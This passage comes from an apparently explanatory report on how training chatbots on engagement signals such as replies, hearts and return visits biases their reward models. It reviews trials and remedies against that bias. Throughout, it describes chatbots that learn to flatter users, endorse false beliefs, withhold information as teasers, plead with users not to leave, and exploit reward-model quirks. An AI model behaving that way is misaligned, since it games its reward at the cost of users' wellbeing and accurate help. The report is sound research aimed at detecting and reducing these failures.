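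Usage limits are an imperfect sign of regret because people set them only if they notice a problem and think a limit will help. Many people who overuse a chatbot will do neither, so a low number of limits doesn't show that people endorse their use. Reminders are also imperfect, because some people who leave at one were about to finish anyway.

A developer could also ask what people would pay to have their use capped. People who already use the product as much as they want have no reason to pay, since they can stop whenever they like, so any positive price is good evidence of regret. A price of zero is much weaker evidence of endorsement, because people may believe they will cut down tomorrow. The amounts also depend on income, and people have little reason to answer carefully unless the offer is real. Real offers cost money, which limits them to small samples.

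Kirk and colleagues tested something close to the reverse, whether people would spend extra time on the chatbot. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to stay and say goodbye to it, and they reported far more sadness at parting than those who left (65.6 versus 35.9). But people also say goodbye out of politeness, as many did to Jessie even while she irritated them. The goodbye rate didn't differ clearly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot.

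### Well-being scales

Standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression or social contact are about a person's life rather than the chatbot, so a pleasant conversation should influence the answers less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on the 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which used four scales to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores.

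These differences were small, and Fang and colleagues didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so someone whose month went badly may have turned to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether a slight overall fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the season.

People assigned the chatbot's more expressive voice talked to it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those assigned the neutral voice, and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the expressive voice led to no worse outcomes. So a personality trait can raise use by about 11% without measurable harm on average. However, the main regressions hold daily time constant, which would hide any harm that the voice caused by prolonging use. Phang and colleagues found the clearest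 signs of dependence and reduced social contact among the heaviest users, and the most common assignment in the top tenth of users was the expressive voice with a free choice of topic.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* included the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. After 21 days, people who had talked to the companion app Replika did not differ clearly in loneliness or social health from people who had played word games. But only 155 people finished the trial, so it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

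Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but their social health scores were no different. The scale may have been too insensitive to pick up a real benefit, or a question about whether the chatbot helped may mostly measure how people feel about the chatbot.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues was large enough to support a much firmer conclusion. People felt better immediately after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points out of 100. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A developer who asked only about mood after each session would have concluded that the relationship-seeking versions were good for people, although the four-week measure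 of emotional health showed neither benefit nor harm.

Scale scores depend on everything else in a person's life, so the effect of one feature is hard to find. Detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 40,000 people per group, which may be feasible for comparing two versions of a chatbot but not for scoring individual responses. Scales can also miss regret. Dana may wish she had gone to bed at eleven but be no lonelier a month later.

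## When a feature linked to engagement is part of the help

Correct answers and fast ones also bring people back, so a developer who penalized every trait associated with return visits would penalize accuracy and speed. Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs free online lessons, tests changes to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on students who are using it. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* that when they made the tutor's hidden maths checks more concise, full responses arrived 33% sooner and students wrote about 5% more messages. The rise in engagement is no reason to undo that change.

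### Return visits and subscriptions as evidence of value

OpenAI argues in its August 2025 post that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep paying for it, so the company's goals match theirs. The argument has some force because a subscription costs money, and people can decide whether to renew it when they aren't in the middle of a conversation. Chai's results also fit the argument, since the label that recorded rejected responses raised retention more than the continuation label did. Some hearts surely go to correct answers, although Meta's heart model learned little about which responses were factual.

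Entertainment complicates the argument but doesn't refute it. Someone who pays for a companion app because she enjoys her evenings with it gets what she paid for, and her return visits measure that well if she endorses them. They don't measure whether the app's answers are true. If the developer of a general assistant trains one reward model on all users' return visits, the model may learn to reward features that please people in role-play and then reward the same features in answers to questions about leases.

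People also return when they have no better option. Teachers require students to use Khan Academy during the school year, so a student who logs in may not value the tutor. Udeshi and colleagues saw their main measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because students who log in by choice are more motivated. Similarly, repeat visits by an employee whose company pays for a single assistant, or by a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, show at most that the chatbot is better than their alternatives.

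Dependence is the most serious objection, because a tool can bring people back by making them need it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students a GPT-4 maths tutor. These students did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam they took without the tutor. A student who has learned less has more reason to open the tutor next time. Another group, who got hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

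OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest for adults who choose a tool freely, pay for it themselves and can tell whether it worked. Even then, it applies only to the product as a whole. Dana's subscription suggests that she values her chatbot, but it doesn't show whether she values its closing questions.

### Clarifying questions and teasers

A clarifying question asks for information that only the user has, while a teaser withholds information from the user. Both draw replies, so the continuation label is the same for both.

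In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 adults discussed their own health questions with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first responses. The other was a version trained to seek context, which did so in 88%. People found the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Conversations about the cause of a symptom were longer with it (4.96 turns against 3.29), while conversations about other health topics were shorter (3.43 against 4.44), though the latter difference could be chance. That makes sense if a question helps most when its answer can change the advice. The context-seeking chatbot also showed its answers in a separate column, so the questions may not fully explain these results.

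But when Sayres and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would prefer for a future topic, they did not favor either one overall, so a label based on whether users return might not reward the helpful questions.

Clarifying questions also have a drawback, since they made people more likely to use wrong answers unchanged in the experiment in *Is That Clear?*. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 39% to 52%, while the share of correct ones rose from 61% to 76%. If one answer in ten is wrong, the questions lead people to accept about 13 more correct answers and one more wrong answer per hundred. Whether the questions help overall then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. People trusted the chatbot most on topics it had asked about, accepting 60% of responses with a mistake there and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

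The questions seem to have helped, since people asked for changes to suit their tastes in 11% of cases instead of 19%. But the improved answers would score lower under a label based on whether users reply, because they drew a written follow-up 40% of the time instead of 54%.

In tutoring, a closing question can be the whole point of a response. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students in UK secondary schools. Human tutors supervised an AI model and approved 76.4% of its draft messages with almost no edits. They praised its Socratic questions, which made students reflect more deeply. Students who chatted with the model did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. A developer who removed every closing question would lose much of that teaching.

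### Detail and padding

Extra detail is useful when it changes what the reader can do or check. If Dana asks how much notice she must give her landlord, telling her that it has to be in writing may save her a month's rent. She probably doesn't need a paragraph on why notice periods exist.

An explanation and a set of sources can have opposite effects on whether people accept a wrong answer, even if they add the same length to a response. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations can make people rely more on a chatbot's answer, while sources help them reject wrong ones. When the chatbot was wrong, 67.5% of the time people who rejected its answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 33.4% for people who accepted it. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could therefore reduce replies, and the response would get a lower score from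 a label based on replies for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether an AI's reasoning was correct. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words. When the AI was wrong, people noticed 54% of the time with medium-length responses, 25% with short ones and 31% with long ones. This is weak evidence for a best length because only seven of the 15 responses were wrong. Each percentage therefore rests on two or three puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

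People may also like detail that they don't read. In an earlier round of interviews, Sayres and colleagues found that participants valued long, comprehensive answers but scanned them. Only one in ten directly answered the clarifying questions in those answers, and one participant thought the questions were rhetorical. Shortening every answer isn't the remedy, though, because the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried made their chatbot less accurate on open questions.

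### Encouragement, praise and a friendly manner

Encouragement is about what a learner should do next, while praise is a judgment of what she has done. "You're close, so try the second step again" is truthful and keeps her working, but "Excellent work" after a wrong answer gives her a reason to stop practising. One way to spot unearned praise is to check whether the chatbot gives the same compliment to good and bad work, because the learner can't tell from such a compliment how well she did.

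There is little evidence that a friendly manner helps by itself. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that personalizing an AI tutor raised students' exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations. The researchers also randomly gave the tutor one of three teaching styles, including a peer-like "learning buddy", and found no clear differences between them. Those estimates were noisy, so a friendly style could still have a modest benefit.

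Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, came closer to isolating warmth. They built three versions of an exercise coach on GPT-4o with the same core content but different levels of empathy, and each participant used all three over six weeks. Neither ratings of the versions nor step counts differed clearly. But people's intention to follow the coach's advice rose slightly faster with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one, by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale (p = 0.03). The team could analyse only 13 of the 33 people who started, so this result may not hold up. If it does, warmth can help people in a way that isn't reflected in their ratings of the chatbot.

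Friendliness can also make a chatbot less helpful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared ways of presenting a chatbot to community health workers. When it appeared to speak for the health department, they followed 90.5% of its correct advice and 9.1% of its wrong advice. When it appeared as a friend, they rejected 25% of its correct advice, and on easy questions its tone made them agree faster without making them think. The formal version may have worked better because it made them slow down.

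### Distress, false beliefs and emotional appeals

A user might write that she is terrified because her neighbours are sending her messages through the television. A chatbot can acknowledge her distress by replying that this sounds frightening, but if it replies that she is right to suspect them, it endorses a false belief. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on immediate approval leads models to confuse emotional support with endorsement, because users reward both.

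Careful wording may not be enough to keep sympathy from being read as agreement. Anderson and colleagues describe families who read a relative's chats and concluded that the relative had counted ordinary supportive language as evidence that the chatbot agreed. Sympathy is more likely to help such a person if the same response also offers an everyday explanation or suggests someone to check with.

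Even a plea to stay in the conversation can help the user. When Jessie complained that a user was leaving already, the complaint did nothing for the user. But if a user says goodbye after hinting that she plans to hurt herself, a plea to stay until she has called someone may be the most useful thing the chatbot can write. A developer who penalized every emotional reply to a goodbye would suppress this plea along with the complaint.

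### Testing one feature in four steps

These examples suggest that a developer should judge a feature by what it does in a particular kind of conversation. A test of one feature could have four steps:

1. Have a program delete the feature for a random half of users and keep the rest of the response.
2. Measure whether users complete their task. When the user wants to learn something, measure what she can do later without the chatbot.
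3. Ask users some days later whether they are glad of the conversation, by a route that also reaches people who have stopped using the product.
4. Compare the effect across kinds of task.

Khan Academy is a good example to follow for the second step. For exercises, it mainly measures how often students get the next question right without the tutor's help. The number of messages is a secondary measure and can mislead. Upgrading the model that checks the maths raised success on the next question by 3.4%, with an equally large margin of error, while students wrote 3.5% fewer messages. Trimming that model's guidance to the tutor raised the number of messages by 7.7%, but students' active engagement with the material fell by 18%, as rated by a language model.

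The measure leaves out students who ask the tutor for help again on the next question, so a change that made weaker students more dependent on the tutor could raise the average by removing them from it. Counting those students as not yet successful would avoid this.

### Applying the test to an offer of further help

Some GPT-5 models end more than half of their answers by offering further help, so it matters whether these offers are useful. The table gives invented results for four possible cases. Each number is the percentage-point difference between users who see the offer and users for whom the program deletes it. Of these users, 30% want a letter written and 70% want a fact.

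| What the offer does | Users who reply | Task success | Glad of it a week later | Task success by kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change for letters or facts |
| Draws replies only | +15 | 0 | −4 | No change for letters or facts |
| Helps everyone | +15 | +6 | +5 | +6 for letters, +6 for facts |
| Helps with letters | +15 | +2 | +1 | +9 for letters, −1 for facts |

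Deleting the offer identifies the case in which it does nothing, even if the old logs linked offers with return visits. In the other three cases the offer draws the same number of replies, so only the later steps can distinguish them. Task success shows whether the extra messages achieved anything. The delayed question can reveal costs and benefits that task success misses, such as time that people wish they had spent elsewhere, or reassurance for Dana that she could get help with the next step.

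When the offer helps only with letters, the averages across tasks are positive but small, and a developer might keep the offer everywhere or dismiss it as not worthwhile. The breakdown by task shows that the chatbot should offer to draft letters and stop making offers to people who only wanted a fact.

The breakdown can also make a useful effect easier to detect. If 70% of tasks succeed without the offer, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 8,400 answers per version. Detecting the 9-point gain among letter writers takes about 415 answers per version from them, or 1,400 per version from all users. Confirming the 1-point loss among people who wanted a fact would take about 33,600 answers per version from them, so the developer would probably have to decide how to handle that group without firm evidence.

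The developer should choose the kinds of task before seeing the results, because comparing dozens of categories will turn up a few large differences by chance. The results can also go out of date. Each time Khan Academy made its tutor less willing to give away answers, students soon found new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappeared.

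## Reducing the bias in labels, reward models and training

Developers who find that a feature harms users can automatically remove it from the chatbot's responses. But if the reward model still scores the feature highly, the next round of training will push the chatbot towards it again. A lasting fix has to change the labels, the reward model, how training uses the scores, or the tests a new version must pass before release.

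### Comparing users of the same kind

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the return rate was 16 points higher after warm responses, although warmth had no effect. Comparing the same responses within each kind of user removes the gap.

| | Returns after warm responses | Returns after other responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seekers | 144 of 240 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0 |
| Task users | 42 of 140 (30%) | 168 of 560 (30%) | 0 |
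| Everyone, unsorted | 186 of 380 (48.9%) | 204 of 620 (32.9%) | 16 points |

A developer can build this comparison into the labels by subtracting the average return rate for each kind of user. A company seeker who returns then gets a label of 0.4 instead of 1, and one who doesn't gets −0.6. The average label becomes 0 for both warm and plain responses. This overcorrects slightly, because the averages include any real effect of warmth. If warmth raised returns by 5 points in both groups, a reward model that could not tell the groups apart would see a gain of only 3.4 points in the adjusted labels.

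The developer should group users by information it had before the response. Grouping by something the response can change, such as session length, can create a new bias, as in the earlier example, where dropping short sessions made an irritating tone look helpful.

This remedy corrects only for traits the developer has recorded. If a program correctly guesses the purpose of 90% of users in each group, comparing users with the same guess shrinks the gap from 16 points to 7.5. With no information about purpose, the gap stays at 16, and collecting more logs only makes the estimate more precise. The developer couldn't tell from the logs that a trait is missing.

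Developers could record the trait by asking users. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Their aim is to let users agree to being challenged, but developers could also use the choice to decide which users to compare.

### Randomizing some responses

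Randomization deals with traits that nobody recorded. The app decides by lottery which version of a response to send and logs the odds, which can differ between users. In the example, company seekers had an 80% chance of a warm response and task users a 20% chance. If a lottery with those odds had made the choice, the developer could divide each return by the logged probability of the version that the user got:

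$$\text{warm: } \frac{144}{0.8} + \frac{42}{0.2} = 390 \qquad \text{other: } \frac{36}{0.2} + \frac{168}{0.8} = 390$$

Out of 1,000 users, that is a return rate of 39% for both versions, which is correct. The calculation requires the odds but not the kind of user.

A language model's probability of writing one particular long response is far too small to use in this way. The system should instead randomize a simple choice, such as whether to keep a closing question or which of four drafts to send. If it randomizes drafts, the log has to include the ones the user never saw. If one of four equally likely drafts ends with a question, the probability of sending a question was 25%. If all four do, that conversation can't be used to compare sending a question with not sending one.

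Randomly choosing which draft to show means that some users get one the developer expects to be worse. Very uneven odds also make the estimates noisy, since a plain response shown to only 1% of users seeking company would count 100 times. Measuring the effect on return visits requires keeping each user on one version throughout, and an app with a million new users would need to include about 5% of them to detect a one-percentage-point change.

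Randomized labels still measure only engagement. Unfinished answers cause users to send more messages, and agreement wins their approval, so a reward model trained on perfectly randomized data would still favour both.

### Counting each user once

Dividing each row's weight by the number of rows from that user gives every user the same total weight, which stops heavy users from dominating the data. If company seekers send three times as many messages as task users, 1,600 rows from 1,000 users then carry about as much information as 1,250 equally weighted rows. The actual loss of information is smaller than these figures suggest, because rows from the same person are not independent.

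Equal weighting changes how much each user's reactions count, but it does not reduce confounding. In the example above, every user contributes one response, and the 16-point gap still appears.

### Replacing conversation length

The developer can also change what the label records. In the earlier example of two answers to a printer problem, a reply label scored the complete answer at 0.25 and the useless advice at 0.54. A label for whether the printer worked would score them at 0.80 and 0.30. Programs can check success for some tasks, such as writing code that has to run, but for most conversations someone has to ask the user.

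Delayed survey answers come closer to what users endorse, but there are few of them. Meta's heart model learned from about 100,000 hearts. At a 5% response rate, collecting that many survey answers would mean asking two million people, and each answer would cover a whole session. Anderson and colleagues describe the result as a credit-assignment problem, in which training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Survey answers are therefore probably more useful for choosing between a few finished versions of a chatbot than for scoring single responses. In the earlier example, about 1,700 answers per version were enough to tell the reminders from the teasers.

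### Training a reward model to ignore a feature

If the labels remain biased, the developer can train the reward model to ignore the feature. The most direct method is to add training pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, who audited reward models with edited responses, also fine-tuned them on such pairs. The share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on a general benchmark held up.

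With engagement labels, the developer could take a logged response that ends with a question, delete the question, and give both versions the same label. This would train the reward model to ignore closing questions, including useful ones, so the developer would need an experiment to check whether closing questions matter.

Edited pairs can be hard to make. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out that it is very difficult to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. Their causal reward model uses a statistical penalty instead. It sorts responses into groups by the unwanted feature, such as length, and adds to the usual training loss a term for how much the scores differ between groups:

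$$-E\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues planted a bias in 1,727 examples. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of them and the rejected response in the other 20%. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measures reliance on a phrase more than agreement with a mistake. From experiments on this and other biases, they conclude that the method reduces several spurious correlations.

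This penalty could backfire on engagement logs because it assumes that a reward model without the bias would give warm and plain responses similar scores overall. That is reasonable if warmth is unrelated to the rest of the text, but in logs the prompt influences how warm the response is. In the example of 1,000 users, a perfectly accurate reward model would give warm responses an average of 48.9% and others 32.9%, because it predicts which users are likely to return. The model could satisfy the penalty by subtracting 16 points from the score of every warm response, which would create a bias against warmth where none existed. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the penalty separately to each kind of prompt, which again requires knowing the kinds.

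Other methods split a reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the score and a part that shouldn't. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tests such a method on data with a planted link between agreement and correctness. When that link changed, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, slightly below the 49% of a model that scored at random. The paper reports that its method generalizes well across these changes, though the models were small networks built on BERT, an old language model.

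*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a similar split made scores much less sensitive to length and flattery. One test adds a flattering opening to a random 30% of responses, whether or not people had preferred them. In the paper's maths data, ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores, the opposite of the usual length bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar reversal in leading reward models and attribute it to developers balancing their training data for length. This reversal makes those models less likely to score a long correct maths solution above a short wrong one, so correcting for length can go too far.

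Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. Wang and colleagues describe them as only a partial remedy, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Reward models trained on the same confounded logs will probably all favour warmth. When drafts hardly differ in quality, averaging may even cause a spurious feature to be selected more often. Suppose that a teaser adds 0.25 points to a draft's score, 10% of drafts contain one, and scores otherwise differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Best-of-4 then selects a teaser about 15% of the time. Averaging nine models with independent errors cuts that standard deviation to a third and raises the share to about 25%.

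### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from spreading

If the reward model keeps its bias, the developer can subtract a penalty during training. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large it must be. They look for a policy that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, and among all such policies they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Their Theorem 6 states that exactly one policy fits, and that training reaches it by subtracting from the score of each agreeing response

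$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting responses to the prompt. If agreeing responses all score 0.4 higher and otherwise have the same spread of scores, the penalty is 0.4 whatever the optimization pressure.

The formula works for any feature that a response either has or lacks, but the penalty it gives can depend heavily on $\beta$. In the earlier example, where 99% of teasers scored 0, 1% scored 5 and everything else scored 1, the formula gives no penalty at $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of 1.7 at $\beta = 2$. A developer who set the penalty during a pilot at $\beta = 1$ would therefore have no protection if later training used $\beta = 2$.

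Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the results may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement at its base rate on average, though agreement can still differ from that rate on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose the base policy agrees 10% of the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, and the reward model favours agreement by $\beta\delta = 2$ on one kind and not at all on the other. The single penalty leaves agreement at 17% on the first kind and lowers it to 3% on the second.

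Unlike a ban on closing questions, this approach keeps their share near the base policy's rate for each prompt, so the chatbot can still ask which state Dana lives in. But it also blocks any increase, even where more questions would help.

The penalty for agreement requires reliably detecting when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that stance is often implicit and that training against an imperfect detector may teach the policy to exploit the detector's errors. Their minimal penalty is theoretical, and they leave measuring its benefits to future work, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

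Sycophancy detectors are improving. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a neutral answer into three increasingly sycophantic versions and three decreasingly sycophantic ones. They kept only the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B whose activity rose steadily with sycophancy along this scale. A simple classifier built on these features matched or beat language-model judges at recognizing sycophancy, and steering the model away from the features reduced sycophancy more than the alternatives they tried.

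That study also shows a limit of tying the penalty to the base policy. The judge rated the model's answers as leaning towards sycophancy even when the model was instructed to be neutral. A rule that only forbids an increase in sycophancy would preserve that starting level.

### Lowering the weight on engagement

Meta's experiment with hearts is the best public test of giving engagement less weight. Han and colleagues conclude that trying several weights effectively limits overoptimization, but Meta's chatbot overused "bye" even at the lower weight. A lower weight reduces optimization without changing which responses the reward model scores highly, so the developer loses real improvements along with harmful changes.

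They propose, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also gives the response a high score. They expect a chatbot's goodbye to meet this condition when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello. The condition could matter a good deal because Meta paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently did not affect which draft won on the heart model's prompts.

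One version of the condition would drop the two least helpful of four drafts and use the heart model to choose between the others. Misplaced farewells would mostly disappear. Teasers that don't affect the helpfulness score would still spread, but less. If 10% of drafts have a teaser and the heart model always picks one that does, the share of selected drafts with a teaser falls from 34% to 19%, because only two drafts remain. Flattery that also raises the helpfulness score would remain.

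### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Any of these corrections can cause bias substitution, the shift from one spurious feature to another that makes audits unreliable. For example, suppose each response ends with a compliment, a teaser or neither, and the reward model favours compliments and teasers equally, with $\beta\delta = 2$. The developer then removes the bonus for compliments.

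| Ending | Base policy | Optimized with both bonuses | Optimized after removing the compliment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 10% | 32% | 6% |
| Teaser | 10% | 32% | 45% |
| Neither | 80% | 35% | 49% |

Removing the bonus for compliments nearly eliminates them, so a developer who measured only compliments would conclude that the correction had worked. But teasers become much more common because they no longer compete with compliments. The correction still helps somewhat, since the two together fall from 65% to 51% of endings. If a response could contain both, and having one did not affect the chance of having the other, removing the bonus for one would not change how often the other appeared.

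The table gives the results of the length-penalty experiment described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 600 training steps each.

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
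| Answers that became wrong after "Are you sure?" | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At the stronger penalty, the chatbot's stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its tendency to abandon correct answers under pressure did not change significantly. The effects at the weaker penalty could be due to chance. Even at the stronger penalty, the accuracy figure has a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. The paper interprets the results as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, but the runs don't show this directly. The chatbot may have become more confident because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers well.

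Lamparth and colleagues report that other researchers found many more attributes that a policy could exploit in the same reward model. The model rewarded 10 of 17 tested attributes that a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

They also re-tested two published repairs on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score and subtracts it. On a set of general prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the old one. On a set of school maths problems, the repair lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points in best-of-N, which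 compares only drafts for the same prompt. The pooled correlation was therefore the wrong measure for best-of-N. Relying on a pooled figure would be an easier mistake to make with engagement scores, because they vary so much from one conversation to another.

### Why the starting policy matters

The paper's central proof shows that the same repair can succeed or fail depending on which chatbot the developer trains. In the table, which adapts the paper's example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes length. With $\beta = 1$, the repair changes each other trait, in standard deviations, by the negative of its correlation with length in the base policy's responses.

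| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

An audit on a fixed set of responses gives identical results in all four rows because the reward model and the audit set do not change between rows. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimizing at least two base policies from different families against the repaired reward model.

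They also recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a correction that merely shrinks the scores can appear to remove the bias when it has only weakened the optimization. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them raises quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information.

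Of the 30 published methods surveyed, five lowered true quality in at least one setting, including the two that were re-tested. Studies of another 12 measured the optimized policy and reported an improvement, but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality.

### Penalizing only length or only flattery

Penalizing only length could make a chatbot more agreeable in personal conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. That is roughly 30 tokens, so a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens would favour the endorsing response by about 1.2 points. The training experiment found no clear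 rise in sycophancy, but it tested factual questions, where the chatbot already gave way to users most of the time.

If a developer penalizes only flattery, a reward model trained on hearts will still favour cheerfulness, farewells and emotional language, because users give hearts for many reasons. If the model is trained on whether users reply, teasers and unfinished answers will probably replace flattery.

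This is a reason to penalize known problems while watching for others, since leaving flattery alone would not be safer. With engagement labels, the developer should measure closing questions, teasers, farewells and emotional appeals as well as the features the paper recommends. Even if none of these features shows a bias, the bias may still have moved to one that was not measured.

### Tests that can block a release

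Before a release, the developer can test the chatbot for sycophancy and hold it back if the result is bad, as OpenAI promised to do after April 2025. This test needs far less data than an experiment on users. Detecting a rise in flattering responses from 5% to 7% takes about 1,900 graded responses per version.

Tests for flattery should compare each release with a fixed standard. If each release may be up to 2 points more flattering than the last, ten releases can add 20 points without failing the test. GG, the version OpenAI restored in April 2025, was sycophantic, so an equally flattering model would have passed a test against it.

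A test blocks only the behaviour it measures. A sycophancy test would not have caught the teasers of 2026. If the system prompt brought them out, any test that left out the prompt would have missed them too. Testing also doesn't change the reward model, so the developer must still find out why training keeps producing the behaviour.

### Leaving engagement out of training

The simplest remedy is not to train on engagement at all. This removes the reward for teasers and unfinished answers, but it also discards useful information about what users reject. That information may be why Chai's retry label improved retention.

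Bias would remain even without an engagement reward. Reward models trained on annotators' choices can also favour agreement, and a company that selects releases by A/B tests on daily use can still spread flattery.

A compromise is to use the engagement model only as a monitor. Han and colleagues suggest using the heart score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The policy is then not trained directly to raise the score, so the score's forecasts should stay accurate for longer. But if the developer picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, the score acts as a reward again.

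### Which remedies developers have tried on engagement labels

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from preference comparisons. The table lists what has public results.

| Remedy | Evidence with engagement labels | Evidence with preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a different label | Chai's retry label kept more users than its continuation label, and Meta's joyful-reply label reduced controversial responses | Not applicable |
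| Lowering the weight on engagement | Meta's hearts, in a live test | Not applicable |
| Filtering the logs | At Meta, barely reduced the heart model's bias against refusals | Not covered here |
| Counting each user once | Used for Ash, without a comparison | Not covered here |
| Randomizing responses and logging the odds | Apparently no public test for a chatbot's reward model | Less necessary, since annotators compare answers to the same prompt |
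| Training on edited pairs | None found | Modest improvement |
| Causal reward models | None found | Less sensitivity to length and flattery, mostly with planted biases |
| Ensembles | None found | Partial improvement |
| Penalty on agreement | None found | Worked under best-of-N in a simple form; the minimal version is untested |
| Penalty on length | None found | Shorter responses, with a loss of accuracy in one experiment |
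| Requiring a high helpfulness score | Proposed by Han and colleagues, untested | Not covered here |

Penalties on a feature should transfer most easily to engagement labels, because they act on the score regardless of where it comes from. Edited pairs should also transfer if an experiment has shown what the feature does. Causal reward models are the least certain to transfer, because warmth in logs is related to the prompt, unlike a planted phrase. An app that already chooses among several drafts could test the whole sequence with little extra work. It would send a random draft in a small share of conversations, train one reward model on those conversations and another on the ordinary logs, optimize a policy against each, and compare how often the two policies flatter users or end with a teaser.
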